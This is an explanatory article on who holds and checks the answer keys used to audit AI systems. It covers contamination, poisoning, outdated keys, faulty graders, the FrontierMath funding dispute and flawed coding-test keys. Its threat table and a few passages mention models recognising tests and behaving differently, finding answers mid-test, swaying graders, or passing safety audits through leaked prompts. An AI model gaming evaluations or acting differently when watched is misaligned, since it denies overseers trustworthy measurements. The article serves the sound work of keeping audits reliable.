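# Who guards the ground-truth data used to audit AI systems

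## What ground-truth data is and how it can fail

An audit of an AI system tests what the system can do, or how it behaves, before people rely on it. Developers audit their own models, government institutes and independent evaluators audit them from outside, and a hospital or a bank may audit a model before buying it. In nearly all of these audits, the auditor gives the system questions or tasks, compares each output with an answer the auditor takes to be correct, and counts the matches. *Ground truth* means those answers, and the labels or checks that serve the same purpose when a task has no single answer.

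Ground truth is whatever the audit treats as correct. It usually sits in an ordinary file, the *answer key*, which people wrote and other people can copy, edit or forget to update. If the key is wrong, or the system has already seen it, the audit still produces a score, and the problem can't be seen from the score alone. The key therefore needs a *custodian*, a person or body that looks after it and controls access to the test items and answers. This job has become harder as models have learned to search the web, write and run code, and recognise when they are being tested.

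### From an output to a score

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced AI models. The *Tutorial* for Inspect, its testing software, includes a toy example that has all the parts of a test. The question is "What is the capital of Australia?", with an instruction to reply with only the answer. The reference answer, called the "target" in Inspect, is "Canberra". A *grader*, here a few lines of code, compares the model's reply with the target and records a pass or a fail. If an auditor has 50 geography questions like this and the model passes 41, the score is 41/50, or 82%.

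Even here, the marking rule is as much a part of the ground truth as the answer "Canberra". If the model replies "Canberra, of course", a grader that accepts only the exact word "Canberra" fails it. A grader that accepts any reply containing the word passes it, but also passes "Sydney, not Canberra".

Two philosophers of science, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the calculation in its general form, as an error rate:

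$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

$D_e$ is the test set, $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ is its reference answer, $f(x_i)$ is the model's output, and $\ell$ is the rule that assigns a penalty to a mismatch. With a penalty of 1 for a fail and 0 for a pass, the result for the geography test is 9/50, or 0.18, which is 1 minus the 82% pass rate.

The auditor uses the 50 questions to estimate the *expected* error, the average over all questions of that kind, including ones that nobody has written yet. Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for this inference: the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. With 50 questions, chance alone leaves a margin of roughly 11 percentage points either side of 82%. Training the model on the test breaks the first condition. But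 the formula takes each answer in the key, $y_i$, as given. If the key is consistently wrong, a larger test only gives a more precise estimate of how often the model agrees with the wrong key.

### The forms ground truth takes

The simplest answer key is a list of letters. HellaSwag, a public test of common sense, gives the start of a scene (a dog groomer at work, say) and four ways it might continue, and the key records which continuation is right. Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues (2025), in *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape*, call such tasks closed-ended because the solution appears in the task. They are trivial to grade, but a model guessing at random on HellaSwag gets about a quarter of the questions right.

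For programming tasks, the answer key is usually a set of tests, which are small programs that run the model's code on inputs the model has not seen and check the results. The model sees a description of the task but not the tests, and any program that passes counts as correct. In "capture the flag" hacking exercises, the model must extract a secret string from a sealed-off computer, and that string is the only ground truth.

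Only a specialist can settle some questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a 10,000-trial test on human genetic variants in its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), and NIST's *AITE Overview* stresses how much careful curation a reference dataset in that field requires. *Golden labels* are labels that trusted experts make or confirm and that others then use as the standard for further judgements.

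Safety tests often store a grading criterion instead of a right answer. A typical test is a list of harmful prompts, such as requests for help making a poison, each with a written criterion for what counts as a violation. For example, a reply might count as a violation if it gives quantities or steps that the requester could follow. A polite refusal followed by the recipe would then be a violation, but a frank discussion of the history of poisoning would not. UK AISI allows for this by defining a target as "the ideal answer or grading guidance".

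When answers are long, the grading guidance becomes a rubric. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the US, the UK and the EU, describes a rubric in its guide *Best Practice* (2026) as a set of scoring levels, each with explicit criteria, drawn up with experts. Language models increasingly apply these rubrics. In the Inspect tutorial, for example, one question is how to store passwords securely. The target answer is strong hashing with salt, and a model decides whether a free-text reply is equivalent. The grader is the model under test unless the auditor names another, as the tutorial's sample command does. This default is suspect because model judges are biased in their own favour, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt reports in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. The International Network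 advises evaluators to check any model judge against human judgements on a representative sample, so the grading still depends on human labels.

### Why testers hold data back

A model can do perfectly on examples it has memorised and fail on the next one, so testers keep some examples, called the *held-out set*, away from the people and processes that build it. The idea goes back at least to 1959, when Bill Highleyman outlined many of the principles in a thesis on reading handwritten characters. He shared his data with other researchers by post. The practice became the norm through funding from DARPA, the US military research agency, which had funded years of grand promises and wanted to know whether anything worked. Under what people now call the Common Task Framework, everyone got the same public training data, and a referee scored the results on data the competitors had not seen. *AI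 and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji and colleagues, 2021) says this approach was also a response to an old and influential charge that the field had favoured attractive theory over performance. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes an early result from a 1987 speech benchmark, in which the most advanced AI of the day could not beat plain statistical methods.

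In statistical theory, test data should stay in a locked vault, as Hardt puts it, but practitioners put their test sets on the internet. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, note that popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations, and that reuse on its face voids the statistical guarantee that held-out data are supposed to give. This did surprisingly little harm for image classifiers. Language models are different because they train on huge crawls of the web, where the tests are. Sequestered test data are now coming back. In the AITE programme, which NIST (2026) set out in a July road map, a neutral third party scores volunteers' models on data that it does not release.

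### Secrecy, integrity and currency

A custodian protects the test's secrecy (the model has not seen it), integrity (nobody has altered it) and currency (it is still correct).

Suppose the 50 geography questions and their answers appear on a website that goes into the model's training data, and the model memorises five of the nine answers it used to miss. It now scores 46/50, or 92%, but knows hardly any more geography. This is *contamination*: exposure to test items or answers, in training or during the test itself, that makes the score misleading. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) compares twenty models' scores on a public benchmark with their scores on newly written questions made to match it, and finds that the public scores were inflated. Vintar and colleagues classify datasets by how much they keep secret: some are fully public, some have public questions but private labels, and some are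 private. Withholding only the labels stops a developer from copying the key, but anyone, including a capable model, can still work out the answers and train on them.

Integrity can fail through malice or a coding mistake. Deliberately altering items, labels or marking is called *poisoning*. If someone with access changes the answer "Canberra" to "Sydney", the model's score drops from 82% to 80%, and nobody looking at the total would suspect anything. Accidents can do more damage. HellaSwag stores each right answer as a number, and the Inspect tutorial has a line of code that turns the number into a letter, with 0 becoming A. If the same line is used on a dataset that counts from 1, every right answer shifts by one letter, and a model that answers every question correctly scores zero.

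Ground-truth data can become outdated even if no one changes the file. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and back again in 2022. An answer key written in 2020 would correctly list Nur-Sultan, but a grader using it today would mark the correct answer, Astana, wrong. This gradual loss of correctness or relevance is called *drift*, and it affects software tests and medical guidelines much more than capital cities.

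These properties conflict. When an answer key is secret, fewer people can spot its mistakes. Keeping it current means editing it, and an honest correction looks much like tampering unless there is a record of who changed what. All three properties also presuppose that the answers were right at the start, which is often untrue of real answer keys.

The main threats follow. "Up" and "down" are relative to the score that an intact test would give.

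| Threat | Who could cause it | Accident or purpose | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items or answers enter training data | Developer, data supplier, anyone who posts the test online | Either | Up |
| Developer adjusts the model to repeated test scores | Developer | Either | Up, often slightly |
| Model finds the answers during the test | The model; an evaluator who leaves files or web access open | Either | Up |
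| Key is wrong from the start | Question writers, labellers | Mostly accident | Down, for a model that knows the truth |
| Someone edits the items or the key | Insider, contractor, intruder | Mostly purpose | Either, as the editor likes |
| Faulty code scrambles the key | Evaluator | Accident | Usually down |
| Facts, software or standards change | Nobody in particular | Accident | Down for an up-to-date model, up for one that repeats the old answer |
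| Grader is too lenient or too strict | Evaluator; a model whose output sways the grader | Either | Up if lenient, down if strict |
| Model recognises the test and behaves differently | The model; an evaluator who leaves cues | Either | Either |

### Rankings forgive errors that audits do not

How much this matters depends on how the score is used. People use capability rankings to compare models, and safety audits to judge whether a particular system is safe enough to release, buy or keep running.

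Model rankings are more stable than accuracy scores. Hardt points out that the order of popular image models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, largely agrees with their order on the much bigger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, which matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch and got the same order, although accuracy scores do not carry over even between similar datasets. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, van Gemert (2026) deliberately chose models' training settings by their test scores, which textbooks forbid. The scores rose, though often by less than other sources of noise, and the rankings stayed essentially the same. His tasks were small and old, and choosing settings this way exposes models to the test data far less than training on the answers does.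 Rankings hold up because an error that raises or lowers every model's score by about the same amount does not change their order.

With language models, the errors vary more between models because one may have seen much more of the test than another. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. That may make the ranking reliable, but it doesn't help an auditor, who needs to know how the system behaves as it stands.

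An audit compares one number with a threshold, so an error of a few percentage points can reverse the verdict. Suppose a system must refuse at least 99% of 500 harmful prompts to pass a safety test, and it actually refuses 95% of such requests. If none of the prompts have leaked, it complies with about 25 of them and fails. Now suppose 400 of the prompts leaked and the developer, knowingly or not, trained the system to refuse exactly those. It then complies with only about 5 prompts, all from the other 100. It scores about 99% and passes, although it still complies with about 5% of harmful requests that weren't leaked.

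In tests for dangerous abilities, by contrast, a high score is the warning sign. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if its model scores at least 60% on 200 questions about handling dangerous viruses, and the model knows the answers to 130 of them, or 65%. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong and the errors fall evenly, about 13 of the model's correct answers get marked as mistakes. Its score drops to about 58.5%, and the developer doesn't have to add safeguards. A leak on this test would raise the score and cause an expensive false alarm, but the developer would have a strong reason to investigate it, whereas nobody has the same reason to investigate a reassuring result.

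The effect of a bad entry depends on the choice of statistic. The International Network suggests mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. In a mean over 10,000 questions, one bad entry moves the score by 0.01 percentage points. But if a single violation fails a system, one badly written criterion can decide the result of the audit.

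## Deciding who holds the answers

A developer with a reassuring score has little reason to look for a leak, so someone else must be able to, and whoever holds the answer key determines who can. The holder may be the developer, a company that sells data to developers, an independent evaluator, a consortium, or a government institute. If the whole test is public, it has no custodian. The name on a test doesn't always show who owns it. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, carried the name of an independent evaluator, but the problems belonged to OpenAI, whose models were among those it measured.

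### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write it under agreements to keep the problems confidential. Most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to an online post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, while no earlier model had scored above 2%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

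A month later, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the funder, which it requested before the November launch and received only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch didn't do this systematically, and many of them never knew.

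The Decoder reports that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on FrontierMath data. Outsiders can't check a verbal promise, and this one covered only training. A company could honor it and still run the test on every trial version of a model, keeping whichever changes raise the score. An OpenAI researcher, Nat McAleese, said publicly that the company had not used the data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. That would rule out this kind of tuning too, but only OpenAI could confirm it.

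Accounts differ on what OpenAI could see of the holdout. Besiroglu described a separate set that Epoch kept private, which suggests that OpenAI had seen none of it. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that Epoch was still developing the set, so no finished holdout existed when OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch AI then explained that OpenAI would receive the statements of the 50 problems but not their solutions.

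Epoch later added a harder set of problems, called Tier 4, and withheld a larger share of it than of the original set, which became Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the numbers for both sets, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* confirms that OpenAI has neither the statements nor the solutions for 20 of the Tier 4 problems. The split below excludes the 12 problems Epoch has made public.

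| Part of FrontierMath | Non-public problems | OpenAI has statement and solution | OpenAI has statement only | OpenAI has neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 237 | 53 | 0 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 0 | 20 |

Glazer thought OpenAI had reported o3's result accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it without its own test. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. BusinessGhana points out that this doesn't show OpenAI lied, since the company's December results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. OpenAI had also run o3, without Epoch's involvement, on an earlier, 180-problem version of the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that the company may have used more computing power or better supporting software.

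The holdouts allow a more direct check. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions it holds, its models should do better on those problems than on the withheld ones. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI can see (18%) and 10 of the 20 that it can't (50%). GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%, respectively. On Tiers 1–3 it did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, 52% against 42%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

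Epoch read the GPT-5.2 Pro result as no evidence of over-fitting, which is fair, but the check is weak. With only 53 withheld solutions in Tiers 1–3, the margin of error on that ten-point gap is about 15 points either way, so the data are consistent with no inflation or quite a lot of it. The 20 withheld problems in Tier 4 may be easier, which would mask a modest advantage on the others. Comparing scores on the two groups for models from companies that have seen neither would help separate these explanations.

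None of this suggests that OpenAI cheated. But for the first weeks after the o3 announcement, nobody outside the two organisations could have found out if it had, and OpenAI had a practice test that its rivals couldn't get.

### What each custodian gains

Ownership and funding pull on every kind of custodian, though in different directions.

| Custodian | What it can see | Who pays | What it gains from a score | Who can check it |
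|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Items, key and its own training data | The developer | A high capability score helps sales; a low score on a danger test avoids costly safeguards | Only the people it lets in |
| Commercial data supplier | Items and key, often also the training tasks it sells | Mostly developers | High scores please customers; low scores create demand for more training data | Customers, if their contracts allow |
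| Independent evaluator | Items and key, but rarely the developer's training data | Developers, donors or governments | Attention for a striking result; more work from satisfied clients | Whoever the funding contract permits |
| Consortium | Items and key, held by its staff or a few members | Member companies and grants | Members share an interest in an easy test, but each gains when a rival does badly | Rival members |
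| Government institute | Items and key, sometimes secret material too | Taxpayers | No sales to protect, though a government may prefer one result | Legislators, state auditors, agencies that use the results |
| Nobody (full publication) | Everyone sees everything | Whoever wrote the test | There is no custodian to gain | Anyone |

The developer clearly benefits. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and advertised GPT-5.2 Thinking's score of 40.3% on it as a new state of the art. But developer custody also lets the company test a model months before release on questions that stay in-house, which may be valuable for a test of weapons knowledge. It becomes a problem when the same score also has to convince outsiders.

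Commercial suppliers have a less obvious conflict. Scale AI sells training data to developers and also runs the SEAL leaderboards, which rank models on unpublished questions written by experts. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, argue that this double role can favour clients even if no questions leak, because the training tasks Scale AI sells may resemble those in its tests. Mercor, a start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and judge material for AI companies, also sells both training data and evaluation. About 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build AI models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. A supplier in that position would risk losing revenue by publishing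 a result that embarrassed a large customer.

An evaluator can take a developer's money and remain independent. According to Epoch AI, xAI paid it to test Grok 4 and gave it free computing credits, but Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. It published a score of 2% on Tier 4, which probably understates the model slightly because connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems. Epoch's earlier contract with OpenAI was more restrictive, and Epoch had needed OpenAI's consent to say who funded FrontierMath.

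Consortia spread control among competitors. MLCommons, whose members include AI developers, chip makers and universities, runs a safety benchmark with public practice prompts and hidden official ones. A company that suspects a rival of getting special treatment has the motive and the standing to complain. Rivalry doesn't protect against a weakness that all the members share, such as a test that all their models pass.

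### Open tests and closed tests

There are good reasons to publish a test in full. Anyone can rerun an open test, examine the questions a model got wrong, and argue that the test doesn't measure what it is supposed to. A small university group can do this as well as a large company can. Stanford publishes the prompts, model outputs and scoring code for its HELM tests for this reason, and withholds only some medical items to protect patients. Defenders of open tests accept that models will train on them, and propose continually adding new ones.

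The best argument for openness is that it helps outsiders find errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Publishing the problems and answers might have exposed some of these errors earlier, since any mathematician who disagreed with an answer could have reported it.

The argument for closed tests starts from contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test problems during training. Truong and colleagues cite an informal check from 2023 in which GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and 0 out of 10 recent ones. Supporters of closed tests accept scores that nobody can reproduce in order to avoid scores that mostly reflect recall.

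There is also an economic argument, which applies even to developers who never copy an answer. Truong and colleagues treat the test as a contest in which the custodian first fixes how it will reward results and the developer then decides where to put its effort. Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide between coding and safety, each unit earns one point, and the published score gives coding 90% of the weight. The developer puts everything into coding and scores 9. Now suppose the custodian will choose at random, after the work is done, between this weighting and its reverse. Putting everything into coding then scores either 9 or 1, while an even split always scores 5. Both average 5, so a developer that dislikes risk will split its effort.

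The economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer showed that hiding the weights in this way can beat the best fully open scheme. Their result requires a risk-averse developer that knows better than the custodian which task it finds easy. The value of secrecy also depends on whether preparing for a test improves the model or only games the test. A company that practises on published coding problems may improve its model's coding, in which case secrecy would discourage useful work. But practising on the exact prompts in a refusal audit is hardly ever useful.

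Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content (its questions, answer key and marking rules) private while making its design public. The design includes what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. Their model is the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Its owner, the College Board, keeps the live questions confidential but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

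The proposal is sensible as far as it goes, but it is unclear about whether the marking rules should be public. It would hide the rule for matching an output to the key, yet it says scoring criteria should be transparent. Since one badly written criterion can decide an audit, someone other than the custodian needs to read the criteria. Readers also can't find a wrong answer in the key from the test's public design alone, so a closed test needs at least one outside reader who has the full key.

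Secrecy can also end on a fixed date. First Proof (2026), an academic project that tests AI on research mathematics, ran five systems on ten problems between 2 and 5 October 2026, giving each system 24 hours. Thirty experts then met to grade the solutions without knowing which system had written them. On 14 October the project published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the system logs, so outsiders can now check all of it. Publication also means the ten problems can't be reused, so the organisers need new ones for the next batch in January 2027.

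Some tests use problems that nobody has solved, so there are no answers to leak. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. With $300 to spend on each problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and four other systems solved none. Contamination is still possible because parts of a proof may already be in the literature, and the test also depends on the formal statement capturing the right conjecture. The bigger limitation is that very little of what audits measure can be checked this way; no program can prove, for example, that an answer about poisons is harmless.

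### How older fields sequester test data

Governments have run closed tests of face recognition algorithms for decades. In the Face Recognition Vendor Test, NIST measures companies' algorithms on images that it keeps from them. In the 2006 round, every vendor faced the same data under the same conditions. NIST often keeps the images secret even after a round ends, so that a company can't tune its next product to them. Truong and colleagues report that NIST does publish its protocols, each vendor's rates of false matches (two people taken for one) and false non-matches (one person taken for two), and analyses of errors, including differences between demographic groups. Any vendor may enter. Truong and colleagues rate NIST highly for trust because it has no commercial stake, but note that outsiders get a limited view of the specific tasks.

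Vendors give NIST their algorithms, so NIST can test them without sending out its images. Most auditors of language models lack this advantage because developers usually keep their models on their own servers. Auditors have to send their questions there, and the company could store every one, whereas a student leaving the SAT remembers only a few. Epoch AI says it tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through a different hosting company for data security. Secure enclaves, which are hardware-protected computing environments, are another way to protect the questions.

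Medical imaging has a larger version of the held-out set. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a US collection of scans that began during the COVID-19 pandemic, divides the scans it receives into an open archive that researchers can use to train systems and a sequestered one for testing. Its curators sample the scans so that both archives have a similar mix of patients, which addresses the weakness in the FrontierMath comparison. If a system does much better on the open scans than on the sequestered ones, a difference in patients is unlikely to be the reason, and over-fitting becomes a more likely one.

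Even there, sequestration covers only the custodian's copy. The hospital that supplied a scan normally keeps the original in its records. Sequestration has the same limit for most AI tests, because their custodians didn't write the questions alone.

### Copies that contractors hold

The people who write expert questions and golden labels often work through a supplier. In March 2026 attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI models. Mercor was among the companies they reached, and it confirmed the breach. Fortune (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers.

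It is uncertain how much data the attackers took. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Mercor brought in outside investigators, and its spokesperson did not immediately answer The Record's questions about the group's claims. Meta suspended its work with Mercor. Benzinga reported that OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether the breach had exposed its own datasets. OpenAI said the breach did not affect its users' data. Anthropic also investigated, as did lawyers, and The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) mentions a class action covering more than 40,000 people. Meta's suspension was still in force in July, and Dina (2026) wrote in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had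 lost Meta's business because of the breach.

No company has confirmed that test questions or answer keys were in the stolen files. The press reports concern training methods, customers' datasets and personal information, and Fortune called even the exposure of the datasets unconfirmed. But Mercor's business includes evaluation, so a developer that had commissioned a private test from it could not safely assume the test was still private. The sensible response is to treat the test as exposed until an investigation shows that it wasn't.

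An earlier case at Scale AI involved no hackers. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that the company had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open. Some of the documents were labelled "confidential". Those described in the report concerned training work, and the report did not establish that they included any evaluation key.

Both cases show how ordinary the weak points are. Mercor's project tools can include Slack, Airtable and Notion, according to TechInformed. Many offices use these programs for messaging, tables and notes. An auditor may store the master answer key securely and still have drafts of it in a reviewer's notes, a chat thread and a spreadsheet of payments. A contract with the supplier can limit this by splitting the items among writers, so that no one contractor has the whole test. It can also require deletion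 when the work is finished, but the auditor then has to confirm the deletion, which is harder than requiring it.

### Questions that settle the choice

An auditor can first ask whether a program could verify answers without an answer key. If so, there is a strong case for publishing the test. If not, who should hold the answers depends on what the developer stands to lose. A company's own staff can hold them for internal progress checks. When a score decides whether the company may release or sell a model, someone else should hold the answers, and the company should not own the test.

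The remaining questions belong in the contract, before anybody writes an item:

- Who owns the items, and can the owner stop the custodian from showing them to another auditor?
- Which people at the developer may see the statements, and which may see the solutions?
- Does the promise not to train on the test also cover using it to choose between versions of a model?
- Can the funder delay or block a result, or the news that it is the funder?
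- Do the people writing the questions know who is paying and who will see their work?
- Who outside the custodian can open the key and mark a sample of outputs again?
- Where is every copy, including drafts, and who has to report a breach to whom?

An audit should name the person who can re-mark the results. If only people who profit from the score can see the answer key, an outsider can't tell a sound result from one that is mistaken or relies on leaked answers.

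## Making sure the answers are right

The people who write a test get the first chance to catch mistakes in its answer key, though outside readers who have the full key can also find them. Test writers usually ask experts to check each question before testing any model on it. Audits in 2026 showed that these checks can miss many mistakes. One popular coding test had so many flawed problems that even a perfect programmer might have scored only about 84%.

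### How people make a key

Many answer keys are copied from existing material, and copying introduces mistakes. MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, consists of questions that students collected from free online sources. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found questions whose answer is B in the source but C in MMLU. Software can make copying errors too. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a problem that uses d(n) for the number of divisors of n and asks for d(d(11) × d(20)). Since 11 has two divisors and 20 has six, this is d(12), or 6. The program that prepared the key took the last boxed number in the written solution, which was the 12 from an intermediate step. The grader then failed Qwen3-32B, which answered 6 in all 20 attempts, and passed the smaller Qwen3-8B, which answered 12 every time.

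Test makers who write new questions avoid copying errors but depend more on each writer. The main safeguard is for other experts to answer the question without seeing the writer's answer. A reviewer who sees the answer first may only check that it looks plausible, which is much easier than solving the problem. When a task has no single right answer, several experts can judge each output instead. In the second batch of First Proof, which tests AI on research mathematics, two or three referees reviewed each question and gave each solution one of four grades, from essentially flawless to rejected, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. For the middle grades, they also recorded whether the problem was mathematical errors or inadequate citations.

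The next step is to measure how well the experts agree. A raw percentage can be flattering. If a model gets 80% of its answers wrong, two people who mark at random, each failing 80% of answers, will still agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) compares native speakers of eleven languages with a fixed rater. The speakers and the fixed rater agreed on whether a model's answer was correct for 97.8% of 178 items, a kappa of 0.93. They agreed only 50.7% of the time on whether wrong answers showed a particular kind of reasoning failure, against 45.7% by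 chance, which gives a kappa of (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or about 0.09. An auditor could use these people's judgments of whether an answer was correct as ground truth, but not their judgments of why it was wrong.

High agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct, because two doctors who learned from the same outdated textbook will agree even where it is wrong. When agreement is low, the test maker at least knows that something needs settling.

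People also disagree about how to decide whether an answer is right. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert questions. *About 30% of Humanity’s Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, an outside check, challenged nearly a third of the answers in chemistry and biology. Scale AI, which helped make the test, ran its own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed on about 18%. Part of the dispute was over whether one reviewer's objection should be enough to flag a question. Suppose three reviewers each independently object to 10% of correct answers. If one objection is enough, they will flag about 27% of correct answers (1 − 0.9³). If at least two must object, they will flag about 3%, but they will also miss any error that only one of them knows enough to spot. A sensible compromise is to let one objection start a discussion and have a further expert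 decide the outcome. Scale AI rightly points out that experts often disagree about complex health topics, but if the answer key lists only one of two defensible answers, a system that gives the other will still be marked wrong.

Test makers can then pilot the questions on a few models and read the failures. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) ran fifteen models on 305 closed questions that had been through several stages of review. One answer option still read "thirty percent (10%)". Another question depended on a legal text that the prompt left out, so models could have answered it only from memory.

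Pilots also test the marking rule if the models are varied enough. A grader for multiple-choice questions needs a rule for replies in which it can't find a letter. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) found that changing only that rule, for the same replies, moved accuracy by up to 22 percentage points. The change made no difference for three models that always gave a clean letter, so a pilot that used only those three would have missed the problem.

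Ground-truth data should have a provenance record that lists where each item came from, each reviewer's independent answer, every change with its reason, and who has seen the item. *Are We Done with MMLU?* says MMLU's errors are hard to trace because its makers documented their procedure poorly. Good records also make errors easier to fix. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. In one case the grader was wrong, so Epoch could re-mark the answers it had saved. In the other the problem statement was wrong, so Epoch had to run the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10% on the tier.

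### Coding tests that reject working code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024. Each problem comes from an issue that volunteers had already fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the issue's description and the code from before the fix, and the answer key is a set of tests that its new code must pass. To check the answer key, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from an older set, with three people checking each one independently, and kept the 500 that seemed sound.

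Many of them weren't, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company picked out 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Number of problems |
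|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they demand one particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check for things the description never asked for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One narrow test comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The volunteers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`. The description doesn't mention this name, but the tests import it, so a working solution that uses any other name fails before the tests start. A test that was too wide comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original change fixed three problems in one function and the tests cover all three, but the description given to the model covers only one.

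The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full set of 500, so a perfect programmer who failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. By November 2026 the best score was 83%, as listed on Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page of model results. A model with that score may still have failed some fair problems and passed some unfair ones, because it can guess the function name that a narrow test requires or remember it from training. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and leaked solutions were its other reason for abandoning the test.

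The audit also covered only one kind of error. The engineers looked at problems that o3 often failed, where one would expect to find tests that reject good code. Tests that accept bad code would mostly be among the other 362 problems, which o3 solved consistently. To find those, an auditor has to review a sample of passes as well. Because the audit looked only at problems o3 often failed, the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole set, and the 16.4% is closer to a minimum.

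OpenAI says that tracking progress in coding is an important part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks from its models. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so anyone who assumed the benchmark's answer key was correct could have concluded that progress in coding was slowing.

### FrontierMath's corrected key

Epoch AI's earlier checks had suggested that few FrontierMath problems were wrong. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem before the launch. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. A year later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gave the original estimate of the error rate as 7%. By then, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the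 problems, but it assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

In May 2026 Epoch AI posted a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but promised a thorough human review before it released new scores. It published the corrected version on 12 June. The counts below come from its changelog.

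| Part of FrontierMath | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems left | Share corrected or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

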